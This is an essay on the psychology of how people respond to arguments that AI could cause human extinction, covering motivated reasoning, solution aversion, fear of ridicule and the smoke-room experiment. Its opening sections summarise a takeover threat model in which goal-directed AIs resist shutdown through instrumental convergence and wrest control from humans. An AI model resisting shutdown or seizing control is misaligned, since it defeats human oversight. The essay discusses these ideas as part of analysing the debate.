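# Motivated reasoning and status threat in responses to arguments that AI could end humanity

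## What there is to explain, and the terms needed

Some AI researchers argue that superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently without control over its future. This possibility is usually called existential risk from AI. Many people reject the argument within seconds of first hearing it, and writers on the subject disagree about why. Some think people are motivated to reject the conclusion because it is frightening, embarrassing to hold in company, or makes human intelligence look less important. Others reply that sensible people quickly reject most predictions of doom, and some add that the believers' motives should be examined instead.

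In a hypothetical dinner conversation, a woman tells her brother that companies are trying to build machines smarter than people, that nobody knows how to give such machines the goals people would want them to have, and that the result might kill everyone. He immediately replies, "We can just turn it off." He may be right, but he hasn't asked why a machine would have goals at all, or what a machine smarter than he is would do about the switch. His reply is a quick counterargument, which is an objection someone makes immediately on first hearing the risk argument, before examining its steps.

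### The argument he was answering

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lays the argument out in three steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk):

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed, meaning that it pushes toward some outcome.
2. The outcomes these systems push toward will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
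3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it away from humans.

Grace gives reasons for each step. Goal-directed systems are economically valuable because an owner can give them an objective and leave the planning to them, and training may produce them even where nobody intended it. On the second step, nobody has a reliable way to give a machine human goals, and a goal can be useful for years before it becomes disastrous. A system whose only objective is to maximise company revenue might enrich its owner for a while, then gain enough influence to pursue revenue at everyone else's expense. The loss of control in the third step could happen quickly, through self-improvement or some destructive technology, or slowly, as the machines accumulate power and resources.

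The claim that an AI would resist being switched off rests on a further idea, instrumental convergence. As Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Staying in operation is one of them, because a machine that is off achieves nothing. On this reasoning, a system would resist shutdown whatever its task, without fearing death. So the full argument already has a reply to the brother, good or bad, but he had not heard it.

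Grace considers the case incomplete, and most of the post lists gaps in it. A system might work toward a goal in ordinary ways without seizing every opportunity to advance it. Or a machine might learn human values about as well as existing machines learn what faces look like, and that might be close enough. These objections reach the same conclusion as many quick ones, but after more thought. Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* likewise describes a sceptical view that developed over an article, replies to commenters and an email correspondence with the psychologist Steven Pinker. An objection is "quick" because of how a person arrived at it, regardless of its quality.

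### What people say first

The common quick counterarguments fall into five groups.

One objection is that the danger is far off. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, as head of the Allen Institute for AI, treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, in MIT Technology Review, disputes this. The objection is harder to rely on in 2026, when newspapers tell readers to expect machines smarter than humans within a few years.

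Some people respond that the danger is impossible. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, holds that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Pinker similarly objects that writers on the risk treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that can be extrapolated upward without limit. Alexander quotes and disputes this objection in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Others say more briefly that AI only predicts the next word, or will never be conscious.

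*We can switch it off.* In the 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this perhaps the most common response among AI researchers, so experts give the brother's reply too. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave it in 2016 when he asked whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues note that by 2023 Schmidt was himself voicing concern about existential risk, though mainly from malicious use. "Can't we just put it in a box?" and Pinker's advice not to build a doomsday computer belong here too.

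*It distracts from present harms.* The science writer Philip Ball (2026) makes this objection in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. In a letter in the Los Angeles Times' *AI isn’t the only danger to humanity that companies should rein in* (2026), a San Diego reader thought AI was unlikely to kill everyone within a decade but was "already killing some of us right now", through chatbots that encourage suicide and data centres that pollute. This objection is about where attention and money should go, and it could hold even if the risk of extinction were real.

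In Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, objects that the scenarios are science fiction and appeal to a childish style of thinking. Not every newcomer to the argument objects, though, and films can also make the danger seem more plausible. Another letter-writer in the Los Angeles Times recalled HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses to open the pod bay doors, as a picture of what might actually go wrong.

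Russell has a coarser division, based on how he has seen technical audiences respond to the subject. Some listeners answer with denial, giving a reason why the problem can't be real. Some answer with deflection, granting the problem but saying that nobody should work on it, because it is unsolvable, because other things matter more, or because it is best not to mention it. The rest offer an instant solution, beginning "can't we just". On this scheme, "far off", "impossible" and "science fiction" are denials, the complaint about distraction is a deflection, and the off switch is an instant solution. The categories overlap, since "there is an easy fix" and "there is no problem" mean much the same thing in conversation, and Russell's own article discusses the off switch among the forms of denial.

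*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey that sorts more than thirty objections under six headings, quotes in full the passage in which Russell makes the division. Priorities objections include "too far" and "something else is more important". The thirteen technical objections, the largest group, include "superintelligence is impossible", "AI doesn't have a body and so can't hurt us" and "we can always just turn it off". The objections about AI safety are that safety research cannot succeed, or cannot begin yet. Ethical objections include the view that smarter beings deserve to win. The last two headings cover "biased" objections and miscellaneous ones.

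The other headings mostly describe what an objection says, but the "biased" heading groups objections by their presumed motive. Under it Yampolskiy puts "keep it quiet" (talk of danger might lose the field its funding) and "heads in the sand", Alan Turing's name for the hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful. Yampolskiy may have judged these cases correctly, but a list that sorts some objections by presumed motive cannot then be used as evidence that motives produced them. A longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), has the same problem. In the introduction, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy promise to reveal the critics' motivations implicitly, but some pages later they take the safer position that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive.

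Speed does not show that an objection is wrong, either. A physicist can reject a perpetual-motion machine in a moment. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, in The American Conservative, describes growing up with school drills for nuclear war, then hearing about nuclear winter, then about climate collapse. That history explains the writer's doubts about the new warning well enough without any hidden motive. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, complains that many "no worry" arguments are intuitions of people who feel certain but offer no convincing chain of reasoning. That is a fair complaint about a debate, though people often have sound intuitions that they cannot spell out. Even Russell, in a passage that the blog review *Book Review* (2020) quotes with approval, allows that reasonable objections could exist, though he says he has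 yet to see one.

### Motives, standing and silence

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which what a person wants to be true, or finds useful to believe, shapes their conclusion, usually without their noticing. For example, a man who has just bought a used car hears a rattle and concludes that the road is rough. He sincerely believes this and may be right, but his reasoning is motivated because he would have suspected the engine first if the car had been his neighbour's.

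Status is the respect and deference a person receives from others in a group. Someone whose remarks usually settle discussions at the office may have no status at the tennis club. Status threat is the prospect of losing that standing, and two largely unrelated kinds matter here. The first comes from holding an opinion. A teacher who tells her colleagues that her house is haunted will find that they take her less seriously. The second comes from being outdone, as when an uncle who always knew the way lost that standing once everyone had a map on their phone.

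Seth Baum, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggests that superintelligence could threaten people's sense of self-worth and so give them a reason to reject information about it. This threat is roughly of the second kind. Self-worth is a person's own estimate of themselves and status is other people's, but when one falls, the other tends to fall too. Unlike embarrassment over an opinion, being outdone by a machine does not depend on having an audience.

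Preference falsification means saying in public something other than what one privately thinks, because one expects others to react badly to one's real view. For example, an employee might praise a manager's plan in a meeting while privately thinking it hopeless. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view and wrongly believe that few others do. In a lecture where most students are confused, nobody may raise a hand when the lecturer asks for questions, so each confused student concludes that the rest have understood. Preference falsification can occur without pluralistic ignorance, since everyone in an office may know that everyone else thinks the plan hopeless and still praise it.

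These terms matter because three different conditions all look like a lack of concern from outside: a person may have heard the argument and not believe it, believe it and keep quiet, or never have considered the matter. Surveys and commentators easily conflate them, and so does Yampolskiy's list. Its entry "keep it quiet" and a later one about not wanting to anger important AI researchers are reasons for not speaking, not reasons to think the risk is small.

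Until recently, the most common of the three conditions was probably never having considered that AI could end humanity. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, posted a warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 150 million views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026). The blog essay *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* points out that such fears were common among AI researchers, and no secret, for years before the post brought them to the wider public.

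In *AI #189*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the later spread of open concern as a "preference cascade", which normally means that people reveal hidden opinions as they see others voice theirs. Some of it surely was that, but many of the newly worried people had no opinion to hide in August. People can also hear about the danger without believing in it. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio recalls that he had read books on the danger but didn't take it seriously until he thought of his children and grandchild.

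### Rival explanations and what each predicts

The brother's sentence fits every explanation on offer, so telling them apart takes evidence of other kinds.

If people reject the argument to protect themselves from a painful conclusion, they should reject it less readily when the conclusion is easier to bear, for instance when the speaker mentions something they could do about it, even though this has little bearing on whether the steps of the argument are sound. They should also tend to replace a failed objection with a new one without losing confidence.

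If people mainly fear ridicule or denunciation (public condemnation of a person for a view or a job, as distinct from criticism of the argument), they should admit to more worry in an anonymous survey than in front of colleagues, and speak up once respected people have done so. If the problem is instead that AI outdoes the abilities that earn people their standing, anonymity should matter much less. Among people who know equally much about AI, those who make their living from these abilities should then respond differently from those who don't.

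If quick rejection is instead reasonable, objectors should doubt other forecasts of catastrophe to a similar degree, and they should change their minds when given good evidence or a good answer. The writer in The American Conservative reports something similar. After years of failed doomsday predictions, he asked a chatbot how AI could cause extinction and found some of the answers plausible enough to shake him.

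The charge against the believers needs the same kind of test. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations are beyond everyone else, and that the extinction story is part of this myth. If a desire for money or admiration produces the belief, people should be more concerned where concern brings them either one, and they should stay concerned even when the reasons they first gave no longer hold.

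Motives may also have little effect, and people may disagree because they start from different premises about, for example, how soon superintelligence will come or how hard it will be to control. If so, two people who agree on the premises should give similar estimates of the risk, even if one works for an AI company and the other campaigns against it.

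## The view that rejection protects people from a painful conclusion

Yoshua Bengio began his research career in 1986 and for most of it gave little thought to whether AI might be dangerous. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he tries to explain why he was slow to worry. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines smarter than themselves. Bengio understood the argument, but he didn't take in what it meant for him and his career, and he went on feeling good about his work. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, and the ones he found suggested to him that such systems were still a long way from deliberate reasoning. Over the next month or two, though, he grew more and more impressed by what it could do.

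Bengio's explanation is that accepting the argument would have meant questioning the value of his work, and with it his own worth. Most people want to think of themselves as good, and this gives them the energy to carry on. Suspecting that they have helped build something hugely destructive is painful, so they dismiss the thought or look for a reassuring argument. Bengio admits that on some days he still wishes he could do the same.

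This account involves two kinds of pain, guilt and fear. Guilt mainly affects people who build AI, many of whom also have pay and shares at stake. Bengio's fear was for his grandson, who was then 20 months old. The brother at the dinner table in the earlier example has no reason to feel guilty, so if he is protecting himself from a painful conclusion, the pain is probably fear.

Bengio can describe how his change of mind felt, but he is less well placed to know what caused it. In 2019 he also had ordinary reasons not to worry. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his lab were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, he revised his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and his concern grew over the same months. Someone with the same beliefs and no feelings about the matter might have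 changed his mind at the same time. Researchers also normally look for failures in a new system, especially if they have argued in print that such systems lack something important. These ordinary reasons explain less well why Bengio remembers "somehow looking the other way".

Bengio asks people with strong views on both sides, himself included, to examine the feelings behind their certainty. He objects to confident predictions of doom as much as to ridicule of other people's views as science fiction.

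### How a wish could produce an objection

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed several decades of experiments and concluded that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and don't notice that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. For instance, a student who hopes to do well at university may remember more past successes than failures, and so feel that their record justifies optimism.

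Here is how this might work in the brother's case:

1. His sister's argument alarms him.
2. He takes the alarm as a sign that something he doesn't want to be true might be true, and starts looking for conditions under which it would be false.
3. He therefore asks himself "what is wrong with this?" rather than "is this right?" People who test an idea tend to look for cases that fit it, so his question brings objections to mind and not supporting reasons.
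4. He remembers that machines have off switches.
5. This would sound sensible to a neutral listener, so he says it and stops thinking.

Kunda had some evidence that feelings matter at the second step. When experimenters persuade people to act against their own opinions, for example by giving a speech for the other side, people often shift their opinions toward what they have just said, apparently to avoid feeling foolish. They didn't shift when the experimenters had given them a tranquilliser. But the last three steps don't require a wish. Kunda raises the possibility that a motive only determines which question people ask, and that ordinary habits of thought produce the answer. A brother who enjoys arguing would ask himself the same question and also think of the off switch.

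The process also leads people to examine unwelcome claims more strictly than welcome ones. Someone who likes a claim can accept it after finding one good reason for it, but someone who dislikes it keeps looking for a reason to reject it. The longer search makes them more likely to reject a sound argument, even if they judge each objection by the same standard as someone who stops sooner. Suppose each objection to a sound argument has a 0.2 chance of seeming good enough. If the objections are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is 0.8 to the power *n*, so a person who tries two objections finds a satisfying one 36% of the time, and a person who tries ten finds one 89% of the time.

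An objection found after a long search is also much weaker evidence that the argument is flawed. Suppose that an objection seems good enough half the time if the argument is flawed and a fifth of the time if it is sound. A single attempt is then 2.5 times as likely to succeed against a flawed argument. Over ten attempts, though, the chance of at least one success is 99.9% against a flawed argument and 89% against a sound one, so finding an objection is almost no evidence of a flaw. Someone who remembered that the first nine objections had failed should conclude that the argument was probably sound, because nine failures followed by a success are about 27 times as likely if it is sound. These figures exaggerate how easily a determined person can find an objection that seems good enough, because real objections aren't independent (if one reason for thinking that humans will keep control fails,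 similar ones will probably fail too). But people do lose track of how they reached a conclusion, so they may not discount an objection for the failures that came before it.

That last point comes from Seth Herd, who worked on the neuroscience of motivated reasoning before moving to AI alignment research. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd (2026) suggests why people would search in this lopsided way without deciding to. The brain learns from reward which actions are worth repeating, and choosing what to think about next is one such action. If a line of thought seems likely to end in admitting a mistake and reworking many related beliefs, the brain predicts that it will be unpleasant, and attention moves elsewhere before the person has consciously considered it. Being right and agreeing with friends are also rewarding, so a belief reflects a mixture of these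 rewards. Herd suspects that much of the effect comes from people stopping when they like the answer, even though each step of their reasoning may be fine.

People's tendency to reject painful conclusions must have some limit, or they would learn not to see lions. Scott Alexander uses this example in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* to argue that pleasure and pain can't train the parts of the brain that recognise things in the same way as they train the parts that choose actions. But a person who sees a yellowish blob in the corner of their eye still has to decide whether to turn their head. Alexander compares this with someone who dreads opening a budgeting program because they suspect they are behind on their taxes. They can learn not to check, even though they can't persuade themselves that they have paid. Alexander offers this as speculation. If it is right,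 fear should make people avoid the subject of AI risk more reliably than it makes them argue against it.

### What experiments on political arguments found

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) gives the most detailed record of people picking apart arguments they dislike. It reports two experiments, with 126 and 136 students from introductory political science courses at Stony Brook University. The students gave their opinions on either gun control or affirmative action, then rated the strength of eight arguments about that issue, four on each side. Taber and Lodge took the arguments from interest groups and political parties and edited them to be similar in length and difficulty. They told the students to set their feelings aside and to expect to explain the controversy to other students.

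The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. Taber and Lodge put both opinions and ratings on scales from 0 to 1, and the balance of the ratings differed by 0.33 to 0.47 between complete opponents and complete supporters, depending on the issue and the experiment. A computer also timed the students without their knowledge. On average they spent only a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, but those who knew most about politics, or felt most strongly about the issue, spent 4 to 7 seconds longer, an increase of 25 to 50%. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge asked the students to write down their thoughts. The students wrote many more thoughts about arguments they disagreed with than about those they agreed with, and nearly all of their thoughts about the opposing arguments were criticisms.

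In a separate task, students chose eight of sixteen arguments to read from a board that named the group behind each row. The most knowledgeable third chose arguments from their own side 70 to 75% of the time. After reading a balanced set of arguments, students who were knowledgeable or held strong opinions generally ended up with more extreme views.

These findings describe Bengio in 2019 better than they describe the brother. Most of the groups with little knowledge or weak opinions showed little or no bias in their ratings, and someone hearing about AI risk for the first time usually knows little about it and has no settled opinion. The timing doesn't fit well either, because Taber and Lodge's biased students spent longer on arguments they disliked in order to criticise them, whereas a quick counterargument takes a couple of seconds. Motivated reasoning could still be involved if the brother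 stops early because he likes his first answer, or if he is repeating an objection that someone else took longer to find. But hurry also causes mistakes by itself. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people under time pressure relied more on first impressions and stereotypes even when they had no reason to prefer a particular conclusion.

Taber and Lodge were unsure whether to call the behavior they had found irrational. A person who has thought carefully about gun control has some reason to trust that earlier thinking over a new argument from a lobby group. They believed that experiments could show when people change their minds, but not when they should.

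*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with a total of 18,815 American participants. In each, people judged information that was identical, or nearly so, except for the side it favoured. In one experiment, Democrats and Republicans read the same welfare policy, but the experimenter told some that Democrats in Congress supported it and others that Republicans did. Ditto and colleagues left out Taber and Lodge's study because its arguments for the two sides differed in content, so a student who rated one side's arguments higher might have been responding to a real difference in quality.

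Across the 51 experiments, the average correlation between how people judged the information and whether it suited their politics was 0.245, so political convenience accounted for about 6% of the variation in their judgements. Herd estimates that this is typically like rating the quality of evidence at 4 rather than 3.5 on a seven-point scale. The 42 published studies averaged 0.266 and the nine unpublished ones 0.139, so the published record may overstate the effect, although another check by Ditto and colleagues found no sign of this. An effect of this size could tip someone who was undecided, but it could explain why a person dismisses a strong argument outright only if small biases in choosing, judging and remembering evidence add up. Herd thinks they do, but says that no study has measured the combined effect.

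Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased, at 0.235 and 0.255. But when Ditto and colleagues asked 951 website visitors how biased the average Democrat and the average Republican were, supporters of each party thought the other side was considerably more biased. This is a reason to take Bengio's warning to both sides seriously.

Later research has weakened two of the more dramatic claims about motivated reasoning. One was the "backfire effect", in which correcting a false belief makes people hold it more strongly. Herd reports that the effect is real but rare. Researchers found it for the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, then failed to reproduce it on even fairly similar topics. The other was that people who reason better are more biased, because they are better at defending what they already think. Kahan (2013) found the most politically biased reasoning among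 people who scored highest on a test of reflective thinking, and related work reported the same for people who were good with numbers. According to Herd, findings of greater bias among experts and the numerate have not replicated, but knowledge and intelligence don't usually reduce bias either. Taber and Lodge's results for their most knowledgeable students therefore deserve some caution, as does any claim that AI researchers are especially good at fooling themselves.

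### When the remedy is the unwelcome part

The explanations so far assume that the danger itself is painful to accept. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, propose that people sometimes deny or play down a problem because they dislike the solutions others suggest. A man who fears the dentist's drill more than toothache may decide that his toothache is nothing serious.

Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) summarises an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then read about a policy to deal with the warming. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, for example through new green technology, 55% agreed. The policy made no difference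 to Democrats' answers. In another experiment by the same researchers, when looser gun laws were the proposed answer to violent home break-ins, supporters of gun control played down how often the break-ins happen.

The samples in these experiments were small, between 120 and 188 people, and part of the result could have a more innocent explanation. A Republican who sees a scientific claim presented alongside a carbon tax may suspect that the source is partisan and so trust the claim less. This would still be a mistake if the source were neutral, but a mistake about whom to trust.

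Campbell and Kay didn't study AI, but their idea applies to it easily. People who warn about superintelligence often propose halting its development, licensing the companies or negotiating an international treaty. A listener who distrusts government, or who hopes that AI will cure a sick relative, might dislike these proposals much more than the thought of an extinction that seems unreal to them. If solution aversion matters, mentioning a remedy will make the argument easier to accept only for people who can live with that remedy, whereas almost any believable remedy should ease plain fear. Solution aversion might also explain some of the appeal of the off switch, which lets people admit that there could be a problem and propose a remedy without giving anything up.

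### Prior beliefs, and fear that works the other way

Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people could draw self-serving conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. The same objection applies to sceptics about AI. Two people might hear an argument that is four times as likely to sound convincing if the danger is real as if it isn't. Beforehand, the first puts the chance that the danger is real at 1 in 1,000, and the second puts it at 1 in 5. If both update correctly, the first ends up at about 0.4% and the second at 50%. The first will look stubborn to the second, even though neither has a motive and both have given the argument the same weight.

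Herd describes a formal proof by Little (2025) that when researchers guess at people's motives from something like party membership and don't measure their beliefs, an unbiased reasoner with different starting beliefs could produce exactly the same results as a biased one. Ditto and colleagues concede that explanations of this kind are very hard to rule out completely, even in the carefully matched experiments they selected.

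Some studies separate motives from beliefs better. In one of Kunda's studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. There was no such difference among men, though men who drink a lot of coffee presumably have much the same beliefs about it as women who do. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the health risks as minor. Celniker and Ditto (2024), whose work Herd summarises, measured people's prior beliefs directly and found that political preferences still had a separate effect on how they rated a study's methods.

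The study most relevant to the fear of dying, which Herd also describes, is by Dawson and colleagues (2002). They gave people a logic puzzle that requires choosing the evidence that could prove a rule false. Only about 15% normally chose correctly, but about half did when the rule implied that they might die early or supported an unflattering stereotype about them. Wanting to reject the rule made people reason better because they were actually looking for a flaw. So even if fear prompted a sceptic to look for an objection to the AI argument, the objection could be a good one.

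Together these experiments make it likely that people judge unpleasant conclusions more harshly than pleasant ones, for reasons beyond their prior beliefs. They don't show how much this affects responses to arguments about AI risk. Most of them concern American politics, where a person's opinions are tied to a party. The caffeine studies are more similar to the AI case in that they involve a threat to the reader, but a heavy coffee drinker also has a habit to defend. Most people who first hear that AI could end humanity have neither a party position nor a habit to defend. Kunda also stresses that people often accept conclusions they dislike. In experiments on persuasion, students who expected a policy such as higher tuition fees to affect them personally were more convinced by strong arguments for it than students who didn't, because they paid closer attention. If this carries over to AI,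 people who feel personally threatened should sometimes be the easiest to persuade.

Fear can also make a danger seem more likely than it is. Someone with a phobia of dogs stays afraid after meeting any number of dogs that don't bite. Herd cites this example from another essay by Alexander and thinks that something similar, though weaker, may happen when people meet opposing arguments. Two people may be equally frightened by a lump under the skin, yet one avoids the doctor and the other is convinced it is cancer. An explanation based only on fear fits either reaction afterwards, so it can't predict which one a person will have.

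Advocates of the protective view sometimes illustrate it with invented characters, who can't show why real people reject the arguments. The forum post *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* imagines Joep, a machine learning scientist who learned as a child to deal with anxiety by denying its cause. When a journalist asks him about existential risk, he gets annoyed, calls the worriers Luddites, and afterwards keeps repeating his arguments to himself. Herd, replying to the post, wasn't sure that Joep's denial counted as motivated reasoning. A real reader then described finding the arguments for doom convincing and having no coherent answer to them, but rejecting the conclusion because it "just sounded silly". This reader used to fall back on the point that people in the 1800s had believed wild things about electricity. The reader clearly rejected the conclusion before finding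 an objection, but doesn't mention fear as a reason.

A better way to find out whether a particular sceptic is protecting themselves is to see whether they apply the same objection to good news about AI. Kunda describes an experiment in which telling people to be objective did not reduce their bias against unwelcome research, but asking them how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite removed the bias. A woman who rejects warnings about AI because she thinks machines will never be smarter than people should be just as firm when a company promises that such machines will cure cancer. If she believes the promise, something other than her objection is keeping her from worrying. If she rejects both, she may be wrong about the machines, but there is no need to suppose that she is afraid of them.

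## The view that people fear ridicule and public denunciation

A person might also reject the argument because agreeing with it would hurt their reputation. Someone who says over lunch that AI could kill everyone risks looking like a crank, or like a member of some group that their colleagues dislike. Similarly, a man who dismisses the argument at a family dinner may be worried about becoming known as the relative who believes in killer robots, and not about extinction.

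Fear of ridicule could keep people who are privately worried from saying so, or it could stop people from becoming worried at all. Evidence for the first effect is much easier to find.

### Why AI researchers avoided the subject

In 2022 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, tried to explain why machine learning researchers so rarely discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. He thought the main problem was that researchers who became worried usually didn't tell their peers, because they didn't want to sound like weird outsiders and expected colleagues to hear the worry as an attack on the field. A common explanation was that researchers' salaries depended on not understanding the danger. Bensinger thought this was only a small part of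 the reason, because they could have talked about AGI far more than they did without coming close to losing their jobs, and many had other good jobs open to them.

Bensinger also described how researchers avoided the conversation. Some argued about whether "AGI" was the right word. Others agreed that AI would have huge effects someday but never gave a date. Others called any discussion irresponsible speculation, and Bensinger said they applied this even to arguments that AGI was more than 100 years away. If that is accurate, it supports the reputational explanation, because people who wanted reassurance would have welcomed an argument that AGI was a century off, whereas people worried about looking unserious would have avoided the topic whatever the argument concluded. But Bensinger was reporting an impression and didn't count cases.

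The field's history gave researchers another reason to keep away. In the 1970s, and again around 1990, AI fell short of its promoters' promises and funders withdrew. Researchers call these periods AI winters. Afterwards, talk of human-level AI reminded people of the broken promises, and careful researchers kept to narrower problems. This stigma applied to hopeful predictions at least as much as to frightening ones, so it could have hurt the risk argument even if nobody objected to the argument itself. The stigma also explains much less of researchers' reluctance now that the largest AI companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence.

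A former researcher at a large technology company's AI lab, replying to Bensinger, recalled that bringing up the dangers of AGI at lunch was a faux pas. The topic could easily distract colleagues from their other work, and raising it was rude because it implied that work they cared about might be harmful. It was also low-status. Colleagues would wonder whether the speaker was "one of those LessWrong people", after the web forum where much of the discussion of AI risk took place. They associated the forum with privileged people who opposed the diversity movement and cared more about imaginary disasters than about real suffering.

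The former researcher concluded that most engineers decide which ethical problems are theirs by watching what their community rewards and punishes, so good arguments make little difference. The researcher's example was an open letter in which prominent AI researchers had just condemned Yannic Kilcher, who had trained a language model on a hateful section of the website 4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there without identifying it as a bot. The letter shows that AI researchers will denounce one of their own by name, but they denounced Kilcher for something he had done. Neither Bensinger nor the former researcher described anyone being denounced for worrying about extinction. The penalty in the lunch story is an awkward silence and a lower opinion of the speaker.

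The story is also one person's memory, and the narrator inferred what the colleagues were thinking. The group wasn't working on anything much like AGI, so "distracting" may have been an honest complaint. Others who replied to Bensinger had heard the arguments and weren't silent out of fear. One, who worked in high-frequency trading, found them weak and suspected they seemed widely accepted only because the people they convinced were the ones who kept discussing them. Another had read most of the introductory material Bensinger recommended and found it long, dated and full of assumptions. Bensinger had claimed that informed disagreement was not the core problem, and these replies are some evidence that he underestimated it.

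At the end of the comment, the former researcher held back a strategic suggestion that seemed obvious, because it would be unpopular on the forum and the writer didn't yet have enough standing there to risk it. So people who worry about AI can also be afraid to voice opinions among themselves. In a later reply, the writer was glad to have kept quiet, having since decided that a half-formed version of the idea could have done more harm than good.

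### The smoke-filled room

In the best-known experiment in this debate, from 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley sat students in a room with a questionnaire and piped in what looked like smoke through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups, and the other five groups carried on even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. Grace (2021) discusses the results and the dispute over them in detail.

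If each student in a group of three had behaved as students did when alone, the chance that none of them would report the smoke would have been 0.25 cubed, or about 1.6%. Someone would then have reported it in about 98% of the groups, but someone did so in only 38%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, based his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" on this experiment. He thought the students didn't want to look panicky, so each tried to appear calm while glancing at the others to see their reactions. The others were doing the same, so everyone saw a room full of calm people. This is pluralistic ignorance about whether there is anything to worry about.

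Yudkowsky then argued that people leave a building when a fire alarm rings because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody looks foolish for getting up. The alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. He argued that no development in AI would ever be such an alarm for AGI, so people had to act while it was still embarrassing. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that those who waited for worrying to become respectable would "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case".

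### Grace's objections

Grace agreed with about half of the essay, including the idea that people often avoid taking precautions because others are watching. But Grace doubted that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed put even though a smoke alarm was ringing. In another filmed experiment, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions, and left quickly once a person in a high-visibility vest told them to. Grace thinks that when alarms do work, it's often because they wake people who are asleep, the noise is unbearable, or the university will make trouble for anyone who stays.

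An alarm can also give people evidence to point to besides their own judgement. Grace feels less silly checking the house for fire after an alarm than after smelling smoke, because housemates can doubt Grace's sense of smell but not the alarm. Such evidence comes in degrees and doesn't have to reach everybody at once. Someone worried about AI might cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gives a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, which is easier than admitting to a sceptical friend that they have a bad feeling.

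History also counts against the idea that people need an alarm. Scientists worried about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) before any single event made worrying respectable. In each case a few people became concerned, looked into it and persuaded others. So Grace proposed a different model, in which being watched makes people slower to express concern but doesn't stop them. One person mentions the smoke casually. If nobody laughs, the next person is a little more serious, and eventually someone goes to look. On this model, a person who thinks AI may be dangerous should correct for a general bias towards seeming relaxed, but shouldn't conclude that everyone else is paralysed.

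Since 2017, concern about AI has spread more in the way Grace described than in the way Yudkowsky did. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a public statement in 2023 that AI could cause extinction, and many people were already openly worried by the time Jacob Coxon's warning reached a mass audience in September 2026. Yudkowsky could reply that gradual concern may still come too late, and Grace's model doesn't rule that out.

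Grace also questioned whether the smoke experiment shows a mistake. If two people in a room seem unconcerned, a third has some reason to think the smoke is harmless, as it in fact was. To know whether groups react too little, researchers would have to compare them with lone individuals in situations that really are dangerous, and perhaps lone individuals react too much. This objection is stronger for the student with two actors, who had two apparently independent opinions to learn from, than for the groups of three real students. The real students' calm carried little information because each was partly copying the others.

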